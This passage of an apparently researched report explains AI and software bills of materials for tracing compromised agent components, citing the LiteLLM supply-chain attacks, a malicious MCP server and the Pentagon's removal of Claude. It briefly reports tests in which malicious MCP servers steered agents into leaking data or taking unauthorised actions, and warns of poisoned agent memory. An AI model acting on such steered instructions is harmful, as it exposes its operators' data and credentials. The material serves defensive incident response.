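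Cost is harder to assess, because neither supporters nor critics offer good figures. Daniel Bardenstein, whose company Manifest Cyber works on AI inventories, told CyberScoop he was concerned about how easily organisations could implement the G7 list. Ngo says the tools for generating AI inventories are underdeveloped and expects some organisations to need analysts to correct and complete the results.

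Friedman and Leiserson reply that a supplier with well-organised, machine-readable records can answer each new question more cheaply. A common standard would also spare suppliers from preparing a different document for every customer. This saving could be large, since a Cybeats tracker listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations in June 2026.

Friedman and Leiserson concede that AIBOMs "do not, in and of themselves, significantly improve" customers' security, but argue that an inventory makes a fast response possible. Software does much of the reading, which partly answers the complaint that inventories are paperwork nobody reads. An inventory is also useful in a dispute, because a customer who finds an undeclared component in a product may be able to show a breach of contract without proving that the component did any harm.

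There is little evidence that buyers act on inventories. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that says it already keeps AIBOMs internally, possibly because it expects government requirements. This shows only that suppliers are preparing. They give no figures for how often a buyer has rejected or restricted a product because of its inventory.

Regulators are the clearest example of readers who can refuse a product because of its inventory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has indicated that it may decline to accept an application for a medical device if the SBOM is deficient, according to Morgan Lewis. An ordinary buyer gains little by demanding an inventory without a plan for using it. The buyer should first decide what it needs to learn from the inventory, because one compiled for regulatory compliance may be no use to a security team, as Ngo warns.

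### What to ask suppliers for

There is no agreed minimum for what an AIBOM should contain, so a buyer who wants one today has to specify the contents. Friedman and Leiserson compare several ways for governments and large customers to deal with this.

| Approach | Main attraction | Risks they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on minimum elements before requiring anything | Everyone works from the same list | Without demand or a deadline, the work may drag on or lose participants |
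| Require an AIBOM by a fixed date, without agreed elements | Creates demand immediately | Every customer asks for something different; suppliers may oppose the whole idea |
| Require suppliers to know their components and answer questions | Can start now, with any record-keeping method | Customers rely on suppliers' assurances; vague duties may produce poor records |

They recommend starting with the third approach while a working group of suppliers, customers and officials agrees on the elements, then requiring full AIBOMs. The payment card industry's security standard already includes a rule of the simpler kind, which requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components but does not prescribe the details.

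On request, a supplier at this first stage would have to assess whether a newly reported risk affects its product and say whether the product contains a particular component or anything from a particular source. Contract law and penalties for false claims to the government would discourage dishonest answers, and outside certification could add a further check.

Friedman and Leiserson think a duty on suppliers to keep records internally will not be enough in the long run, because it would leave customers waiting for answers in an emergency. When a serious flaw appears in a popular library, every customer asks the same suppliers the same question on the same day. A customer that holds the inventories can search them immediately.

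Their draft legislation gives officials 540 days to finalise the minimum elements and another 180 to change purchasing rules, so the requirement would take effect almost two years after the law passed. Agents may look quite different by then. Their draft contract clause for the interim already covers tools and services as well as software, models and datasets, so it suits agents better than the model and dataset fields they propose for AIBOMs.

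Northmere could put the clause in its next contract with the repair-price supplier and test the supplier before signing. It might ask which of the supplier's services use a particular common library and see how long the answer takes.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act contains the broadest legal duty to produce an SBOM. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of "products with digital elements" must produce one in a common machine-readable format. It must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", which is far less than the full set of dependencies that CISA and its partners now expect. The clause does not mention training data or prompts.

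Customers have no general right to see the SBOM. A manufacturer that chooses to share it must tell users where to find it, and market surveillance authorities can demand it when they need it to check compliance. The Act addresses the confidentiality objection by requiring those authorities to protect trade secrets and by not guaranteeing most buyers access. Manufacturers must also take due care when using third-party components, including open-source ones. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

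Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. Their manufacturers must still report flaws that attackers are exploiting, a duty that has applied since 11 September 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) describes a 24-hour deadline for these reports and non-binding guidance that the European Commission published in July. Manufacturers have a practical reason to keep an SBOM before the law requires one, because it is hard to report a flaw within a day without knowing which products contain it.

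The EU's AI Act does not require an AIBOM, but providers of high-risk AI systems will have to prepare technical documentation under its Annex IV. According to Friedman and Leiserson's summary, this documentation covers the system's architecture and software components, how the provider trained and tested it, and where the training data came from. It overlaps with an AIBOM and adds some of the evidence that a list of parts lacks about how the parts are combined and tested.

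The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and changed the timetable for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July and simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI inside regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028.

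Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest were still in development.

The US Office of Management and Budget loosened federal software purchasing rules in January 2026. Its memorandum M-26-05 rescinded two earlier memoranda that had told agencies to collect security attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. Agencies now set requirements according to risk, as Morgan Lewis explains. Executive Order 14028, which led to the first minimum elements for SBOMs, remains in force.

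Medical devices are an exception to this flexibility. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking approval for "cyber devices" to give the FDA an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. None of the US rules that Morgan Lewis describes requires an inventory of models or datasets, so for now a US buyer who wants one generally has to negotiate for it.

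## Finding affected agents when a component is compromised

Northmere's reviewer accepted most components of the claims agent on the evidence available at the time. If one of them later turns out to be malicious or badly flawed, Northmere has to find every system that contains it, then work out what an attacker could have reached from those systems. Ordinary SBOMs help find the systems, but working out what an attacker could have reached requires a record of credentials and permissions.

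### The lookup, step by step

A company's inventories form a graph when someone joins them together. An arrow from A to B means either that A depends on B or that A has access to B. The lookup follows the arrows in both directions:

1. Identify the compromised component by package URL, version and hash, and note the period when it was dangerous.
2. Find every matching entry in current and past inventories.
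3. Follow the dependency arrows backwards. Add everything that depends on a match, then everything that depends on those additions, until a round adds nothing new.
4. Mark a system as possibly affected if any of its dependencies are unknown or withheld.
5. From each affected system, follow the access arrows forwards to its credentials, the accounts and data they open, and any further credentials kept there.
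6. Isolate the affected systems, replace the exposed credentials, and search the logs for what the attacker did.

A program needs to visit each arrow only once in each direction, so the search is quick even for a large company. The quality of the records limits the search far more than computing time does, because one missing arrow can hide an affected agent.

Suppose attackers compromise a gateway library, an invented package that passes requests to AI models. Northmere also has an assistant that drafts reports for managers, and its graph looks like this:

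```
claims agent → orchestration library → gateway library
claims agent → payment credential → claims account
claims agent → policy-lookup server → policy records
claims agent → repair-price server → (dependencies withheld)
report assistant → gateway library
report assistant → secrets-store token → payroll password → payroll system
company website → web framework
```

The search goes backwards from the gateway library and finds the orchestration library and the report assistant, and then the claims agent. It then goes forwards from the report assistant and the claims agent and finds the claims account, the policy records and the payroll system.

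| Question | Answer | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems contain the library? | The claims agent and the report assistant | Ordinary SBOMs |
| Is the website safe? | Yes, if its list is complete | Ordinary SBOM |
| Is the repair-price server safe? | Unknown | The supplier's SBOM, or its answer |
| How much could an attacker take in one payment? | €500, under the new credential | The credential's spending limit |
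| Which other systems could the attacker enter? | Payroll | The assistant's access to the secrets store |

Payroll does not contain the gateway library, so searching SBOMs for that library would never flag Payroll. The SBOM fields set by CISA and its partners cover the dependencies in the graph, but not the credentials and permissions.

The forward search shows what an attacker could have reached, which may be much more than the attacker did reach. In tests by Hao and Tan, malicious MCP servers tried to steer agents into leaking data or taking unauthorised actions, and succeeded in 34.5 percent of runs. Hao and Tan needed a log of the agent's tool calls to establish that data had passed from one tool to another, because the fixed fields of their inventory could not show it. Malware that copies credentials from the machine doesn't need to steer the model, so after that kind of attack Northmere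 should assume the attacker reached everything the search finds.

Chu warns that an attacker can plant something in an agent's memory weeks before it takes effect. Removing a compromised component does not remove what it wrote to memory, so the forward search should also include every store that the agent could read or write to.

### Log4Shell and the evidence for inventories

Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, made the backward search widely known. An attacker could take over many programs by getting them to log specially written text. Google's open-source researchers found that the flaw affected more than 35,000 packages in the main Java repository, over 8 percent of the total. In most of these packages, Log4j was more than one level down in the dependency tree, so a check of direct dependencies alone would have missed it.

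The best-known figure for the work involved comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government panel that investigated Log4Shell. One cabinet department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response. Supporters of SBOMs often cite such figures, but this total includes repairs as well as the search for affected systems, and it does not show how many hours an SBOM would have saved. The board recommended wider use of SBOMs, but also reported that those in use at the time often lacked version information and were hard to process automatically.

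The case for using inventories in an emergency rests mostly on the sound argument that a company cannot repair a library it doesn't know it has. Few rigorous studies compare response times with and without inventories, so it is too early to estimate how many hours they save. The tools that generate inventories also miss too many components for an empty search result to prove that a system is safe.

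Log4Shell was also an unusually favourable case for SBOMs. The flawed code had been in Log4j since 2013, and the affected versions stayed on servers for years, so a month-old SBOM would still have been accurate enough to find them. The compromises that reached AI agents in 2026 were much shorter.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call more than 100 AI models through one interface. Many teams run it as a gateway to several model providers, so it tends to hold the most valuable keys in an AI system, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). An agent framework or an MCP server can also bring it in as a transitive dependency.

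On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. These versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials from machines that installed or ran them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine that ended the exposure, and LiteLLM's figure would place that quarantine before anyone had reported a problem.

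PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time, or roughly 780 a minute. LiteLLM's normal rate is about 1,700 a minute, so:

Share of installations that took the newest version ≈ 780 / 1,700 ≈ 46%

PyPI puts the share at 40 to 50 percent. Those installations had no fixed version and fetched whatever was latest.

Download counts are a poor measure of victims, because an automated build may fetch the same package many times a day. A count of organisations came much later, in August, when *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

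Users learned of the litellm attack from one another. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company investigated an unexplained surge in processes and became the first to report the attack to PyPI. The project's public discussion page was little help, because the owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded it. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the account.

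With an inventory, a company could have checked whether it used LiteLLM, directly or through another package. Finding out whether it had installed a malicious version was harder. FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88 percent declared version ranges that allowed the malicious releases. Only an SBOM recorded during the build would show whether a program had installed one of those releases.

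Companies without such records had to reconstruct them. LiteLLM published two user-contributed scripts that download the logs of an organisation's automated builds that ran during the attack and search them for the two version numbers. This is a backward search that uses logs in place of an inventory. If a log has expired or the scripts lack permission to read it, they skip that build without a warning and may then report no matches. Their default search period also ends at 12:44 UTC, about 27 minutes before the quarantine on PyPI's timeline, so a company that ran them unchanged could have missed an infected build and wrongly concluded that it was unaffected.

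The cause of the attack shows another limit of ordinary SBOMs. LiteLLM scanned its software for security problems with Trivy, a program companies also use to generate SBOMs, and Trivy had itself been compromised. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version and ran it in an environment containing the credentials for publishing releases. An SBOM for LiteLLM would not normally list Trivy, because Trivy examined the product without being part of it. Someone searching for products exposed to Trivy would have needed an inventory of LiteLLM's build tools to find LiteLLM, and a record of the credentials those tools could read to see the danger.

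Deleting the compromised LiteLLM package was not enough, because the malware also installed a separate backdoor on the machine, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. An inventory taken after an upgrade could list a clean version of LiteLLM while the backdoor continued to run.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM fixed the versions of its build tools and began to sign its container images. On 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to an AI agent platform inside the company:

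1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for coding agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but did not revoke it.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token there. The agents needed a token so that they could propose changes to code. This one belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every code repository.
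3. The attacker used that access to steal the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker redirected the release system to malicious code, started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The forward search follows this attack's path almost exactly, from the master key through the agent platform, the owner's token, the repositories and the release system to LiteLLM's users. A record of the token's authority would have shown in May that the leaked key to an experiment put every user at risk, which might have led someone to treat the revocation as urgent. A list of the platform's software libraries would not have shown that risk.

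The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to KIberblick, and the container images stayed up until 14:20. LiteLLM discovered the problem shortly before 13:00. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models it could run with them. Users therefore had about three hours between LiteLLM's discovery and the first known attempts to use what the malware had stolen. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

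The official system had signed the release, so its signature was valid. Its harm extended well beyond the programs that used LiteLLM. Martin cites Microsoft's finding that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine. If Northmere had two agents on one server and only the first used LiteLLM, the second agent's credentials would have been exposed as well, even though its SBOM did not list LiteLLM. Finding every affected agent therefore requires a record of which systems share a machine, which a dependency list does not contain.

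### A model company's package, an MCP server and a skill marketplace

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered an attack that had placed malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages on public indexes. One of the Python packages was mistralai, which programs use to call Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM was able to tell its users that it had not exposed them to the attack, because it calls Mistral's service directly and does not install the package.

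SBOM supporters say an inventory can confirm that an agent is unaffected, but this depends on precise identifiers. A search for "Mistral" would have flagged every agent that used a Mistral model, while a search for version 2.4.6 of the mistralai package would have found only the agents that had installed it. LiteLLM also warned that a user might have installed the package separately in the same environment, so a record showing that LiteLLM was unaffected did not prove that the whole agent was.

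In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service. Fifteen earlier versions had worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent the developer a copy of every email. That version was available for about a week before Koi's report. Koi estimated that some 300 organisations were affected, but this is little more than a guess, because it assumes that a fifth of the package's roughly 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use.

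Postmark had not made the package. An inventory that recorded the real publisher could have shown this before anyone installed it, although many harmless MCP servers also come from outside developers. After Koi's report, a company could have used an inventory to find the agents that used the server and the version each one ran. The inventory would not have shown which emails the developer had received, so the company would also have needed its mail logs. It would then have had to replace any password or key that an agent had sent by email.

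Skills are harder to trace. In February 2026 Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and found that 341 were malicious. Many of them told users to install a supposed prerequisite from somewhere else. An inventory of skills would help a company find any of the 341 it had installed, once it had their names. The inventory might not list the program users downloaded, because that program was never part of the skill. Koi's count also doesn't show how many people followed the instructions.

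### Why the next scan may come too late

An inventory helps once someone has identified a component as compromised. Until then, a malicious release looks like any other new version, and vulnerability databases have no entry for it. By the time they do, the release may be gone from the package index and the company's own systems.

How likely a scan is to catch it depends on how long the installed copy lasts. If that is less than the time between scans, then:

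Chance that a scan sees the component = lifetime of the installed copy / time between scans

A daily scan would have found the malicious version of LiteLLM on a server that installed it in March and kept it. The scan would have had only about a 0.7 percent chance (10 minutes out of 1,440) of catching an automated build that ran for ten minutes and then deleted its environment. The malicious package could still have stolen the build's credentials in that time. Scanning every hour takes a lot of work and raises the chance to only 17 percent. It is better to record the components each time a build runs.

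### Pinned versions

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component, so that a new release does not enter the system until someone chooses it. It protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March, because the image had pinned dependencies. Those pinned dependencies did not protect users in October, when the attacker replaced the image itself at the source. KIberblick reports that the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images, so a company requesting any of them would have received one.

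Those labels also make poor inventory entries, because an entry that reads "main-stable" looks the same before, during and after an attack. A hash of the image would change.

Pinning a package by version number is less secure than pinning it by hash, because an attacker might add a new file to an old release. PyPI recommends lock files that contain a hash of each package, and notes that a common command for listing installed packages records only names and versions. According to an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in July 2026, PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attacker who had added files this way.

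Pinning a component to a fixed version keeps out malware added in later releases, but it also keeps any flaws already in that version. A company that had pinned Log4j in 2020 would have kept the Log4Shell flaw until someone changed the pin.

### Delayed updates

A cooldown makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, such as the three days in PyPI's example. In March, the attackers who compromised LiteLLM also compromised telnyx, another Python package, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the compromised March releases of both packages, as well as the LiteLLM release in October, but not postmark-mcp, which was available for longer than three days.

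One objection to waiting is that it could delay the discovery of malware. FutureSearch found the March attack because the malware ran on one of its machines, and if every user had waited three days, the discovery might have come three days later. PyPI answers that security researchers regularly scan new packages and report malware without being its victims. This seems right for crude malware that a scanner can recognise, but it is less convincing for something like postmark-mcp, where a single added line did what email software often does for good reasons.

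Cooldowns also delay repairs, so Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that update dependencies automatically, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. That exception is sensible, but it means a company has to trust the label "security update". Northmere could reasonably wait three days for ordinary releases and let an engineer approve urgent fixes. This rule would cover its local policy-lookup server but not the remote repair-price server, whose supplier decides when to update.

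### Stored past inventories

A company that overwrites its inventory every night can tell what its agents are running now, but after a short attack it needs to know what they were running at the time. An operator can keep an inventory for every build and every change to a running agent, with the start and end times, the hashes, and the names of the credentials the agent could access. These files are small, and they let the operator find affected agents with a database query instead of searching through logs that expire.

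How long to keep records depends on how long after a compromise a company might learn of it. The attacker in October used a key that LiteLLM had exposed 136 days earlier, so a company that keeps only three months of records could not determine what that key gave access to on the day it leaked. A year seems a safer minimum for agents that handle money or personal data.

Old inventories also help a company choose a version to go back to. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked 20 earlier PyPI releases against its source code and published their hashes. A customer with stored inventories could see which of those releases it had last run without trouble, confirm the hash and reinstall it. The customer still needed to replace its credentials, because reinstalling a clean version does not revoke stolen keys.

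## Keeping services running when a model or supplier is withdrawn

LiteLLM's customers could go back to an older release because copies of it still existed. Northmere has no copy of its hosted language model to reinstall if the provider switches the model off or a government forbids its use. In either case, the claims agent stops until Northmere connects a different model and checks that it works.

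Northmere needs to decide in advance how long it can manage without the agent, and then find the components that would take longer than that to replace. An inventory is useful mainly for finding those components.

### How long a service can stop

A business impact analysis examines what happens to an organisation when one of its activities stops, and how the harm grows with time. Managers use it to set two limits. The maximum tolerable disruption is the longest an activity can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. The recovery time objective is how soon the organisation plans to have the activity running again, and it should be shorter than the maximum tolerable disruption to leave time for problems during recovery.

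Suppose the claims agent settles 300 claims a day, and Northmere's staff could settle 60 by hand. Each day without the agent adds 240 claims to the backlog. If managers decide that a backlog above 720 would break too many promises to customers, the maximum tolerable disruption is three days. They might set a recovery time objective of one day.

Someone then has to check that the objective is achievable. It might take an hour to notice the failure, two to decide what to do, four to switch to another model and eight to run the tests. That makes 15 hours, which fits within a day, but only if the other model is ready to use. If engineers still had to rewrite the prompts and prepare the tests, the work could take three weeks.

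| Measure | Inventory fields that help | Information from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Business impact analysis | Dependencies, which show every service that uses a component; data flows; the agent's authority, which shows what stops with it | Customers affected, cost of delay, capacity to work by hand |
| Maximum tolerable disruption | None directly, though dependencies show which services would stop together | Contracts, legal deadlines, managers' judgement |
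| Recovery time objective | Supplier, version, hash and location of each component; licence | Timed rehearsals, the supplier's support terms |

The licence may determine whether a company can keep using its copy of a component after the supplier has gone.

### Five kinds of withdrawal

A company may remove a component after learning that a release is malicious. More often, the supplier or a government makes the component unavailable, and the company has to respond.

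| Withdrawal | Usual notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Wait, or switch to another model or another host |
| Model retirement | Weeks or months | Move to a different model before the date |
| Loss of access, such as a suspended account | From none to the period in the contract | Settle the dispute, or buy the same model from another seller |
| Legal exclusion | Whatever the government allows | Remove the developer's products, including those inside other suppliers' products |
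| Supplier failure, such as bankruptcy | Often little | Run a stored copy if there is one; otherwise change supplier |

A remedy for one kind of withdrawal can be useless for another. If several cloud companies host the same model, Northmere can get through an outage at one by switching to another, but switching would not help if the law excluded the model's developer. An inventory should therefore name the original developer as well as the company that hosts the model, as Friedman and Leiserson propose. Northmere's embedding model is safer in most respects because Northmere has its own copy and would be barely affected if the publisher closed, though a legal exclusion could still force Northmere to delete it.

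An outage at Amazon Web Services on 19 and 20 October 2025 came without warning. According to Amazon's summary, two copies of a program that manages network addresses interfered with each other and erased the address of DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Software could not reach the database for nearly three hours. Other Amazon services relied on DynamoDB, and customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until the afternoon of 20 October, about 14 hours after the fault began. A company that did not use DynamoDB itself could still lose a service if one of its suppliers relied on it.

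Retirements are easier to plan for. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025. According to its deprecations page, it notified developers on 14 April that the model would shut down on 14 July and suggested GPT-4.1 as the replacement. Developers had three months to replace a model that was less than five months old when it shut down. A company whose inventory recorded the exact model name could have listed the affected agents on the day the notice arrived. If the inventory recorded only "OpenAI", someone would have had to read the code to find them.

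### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Legal exclusion of an AI model was largely a theoretical risk until February 2026. The US Department of Defense was then using Claude widely. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, where Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports. Claude also worked inside Maven, Palantir's data platform.

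The dispute was about contract terms. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department replied that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations.

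On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. CBS News reported that Anthropic was the first American company to receive this label.

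Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, reports that systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence had priority. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance within the 180 days. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative". Applicants also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

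The deadline moved several times, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows:

| Deadline in 2026 | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 27 August | Six months from Hegseth's announcement |
| 2 September | 180 days from Davies' memo of 6 March |
| 29 September | 180 days from a nearly identical memo of 2 April |
| 1 September | The Air Force Research Laboratory's earlier date for its own contractors |

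Davies' April memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. By then a federal court in California had temporarily blocked the designation. Hegseth had banned contractors from all business with Anthropic, but the department narrowed the ban to cover only work on defence contracts, so a contractor could still use Claude for civilian clients.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and the Maven work had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that relying on a single model was a mistake by the Pentagon, whatever the merits of the dispute. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono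 deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's reporting, 정 (2026) attributes the delay beyond August to Claude's presence in several systems.

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 law, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology industry association that opposes the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

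| | District court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the government, 2 to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
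| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" under a hostile company's control. He also cited Anthropic's contract demands, its conduct in the press, and its leaders' questions about Claude's use in an operation.

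The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave weight to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The majority also accepted that the dispute over an ongoing operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. They read the 2018 law as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive.

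Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the model is running on the department's systems. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found this undisputed. She noted that the department could test each new version before approving it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. She also thought the government's conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. On refusals, she described an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it.

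The government's argument later changed. According to Anthropic's October petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the department now says its main concern is what Anthropic could alter before it delivers each new version. This is a more plausible worry than remote shutdown, but it applies to every developer of a closed model. The majority held that Anthropic differs from the others because it openly refused the department's terms. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. In her view, the majority's reading could turn a contractor into a security risk for enforcing its own contract.

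The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, so for months contractors faced one designation that a court had blocked and another that still applied. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

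Even if Anthropic wins, Claude might not come back into use. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, points out that Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. A contractor that has removed Claude would still be wise to keep the inventory and settings of its old system, in case it is allowed to use Claude again.

### What contractors had to find

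On 2 March, before the government had named the laws it was using, the law firm Mayer Brown advised contractors to inventory their use of Claude. Its *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) separates direct use on government contracts, indirect use in functions that support the whole business, and use unrelated to federal work. The firm also told contractors to assess how much each contract depended on Claude and what it would cost to do the work another way.

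Claude could be in many places, and no single kind of record covers them all:

| Where a contractor might find Claude or Anthropic's code | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| In the contractor's own agent | Its AIBOM |
| Behind a cloud company's service | Its AIBOM, if that names the model's developer as well as the host |
| Inside another supplier's product | That supplier's AIBOM, or its answer to a question |
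| In open-source libraries that Anthropic wrote | An SBOM that includes transitive dependencies |
| In the history of a program that developers wrote with Claude's help | Records of development tools |
| In employees' own accounts | A search of devices and expense claims |

Reliance on Anthropic was probably hardest to find in other suppliers' products. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often build on one another's services, so a user may not know that a product relies on Anthropic. Lin's order likewise describes contractors selling products containing Claude, or made with it, to the government.

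Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. One example is MCP, which Anthropic created and later handed over. A contractor could use an SBOM to find which of its programs include an MCP library, but would still have to establish whether a library that Anthropic once wrote counts as an Anthropic product.

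In a memo of 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told some contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. A contractor that first heard of the order from this memo had 23 days to report. If its question had to pass through three tiers of suppliers, and each tier added ten days, the answer would arrive a week late. A contractor that already held those suppliers' AIBOMs could have searched them the same day.

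There is little evidence of how contractors searched for Claude. The Pentagon collected their reports through an online form. On the civilian side, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", in effect asking for an inventory after it was needed. No contractor appears to have published an account of finding Claude with an SBOM or AIBOM, and there is no public count of how many missed it. The case is good evidence that organisations need to know which products contain a given model, but it does not show whether today's inventories would have identified those products correctly.

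A false certificate might also go unnoticed, because the government would have to inspect a product to find a model its maker had overlooked. Turner expected many exemption requests, since most suppliers would struggle to certify that Anthropic was absent from their whole supply chain.

### What a second model adds

Michael's remedy for depending on one model was to use several. How much that helps in an outage depends on what the models have in common.

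Suppose the claims agent needs its hosted model, which works 99.5 percent of the time, and two other services, which each work 99.9 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the agent works only when all three do:

0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.993

The agent is therefore available about 99.3 percent of the time and loses 5.1 hours in a month of 730 hours. Now add another model with the same availability, whose failures are independent of the original model's. Both are down at once only 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, so:

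(1 − 0.005²) × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

The loss falls to about 1.5 hours, nearly all of it from the other two services. But if both models also rely on one cloud region that works 99.9 percent of the time, the combined availability must be multiplied by 0.999 again.

| Set-up | Availability | Hours lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 99.3% | 5.1 |
| Two independent models | 99.8% | 1.5 |
| Two models that share a cloud region | 99.7% | 2.2 |

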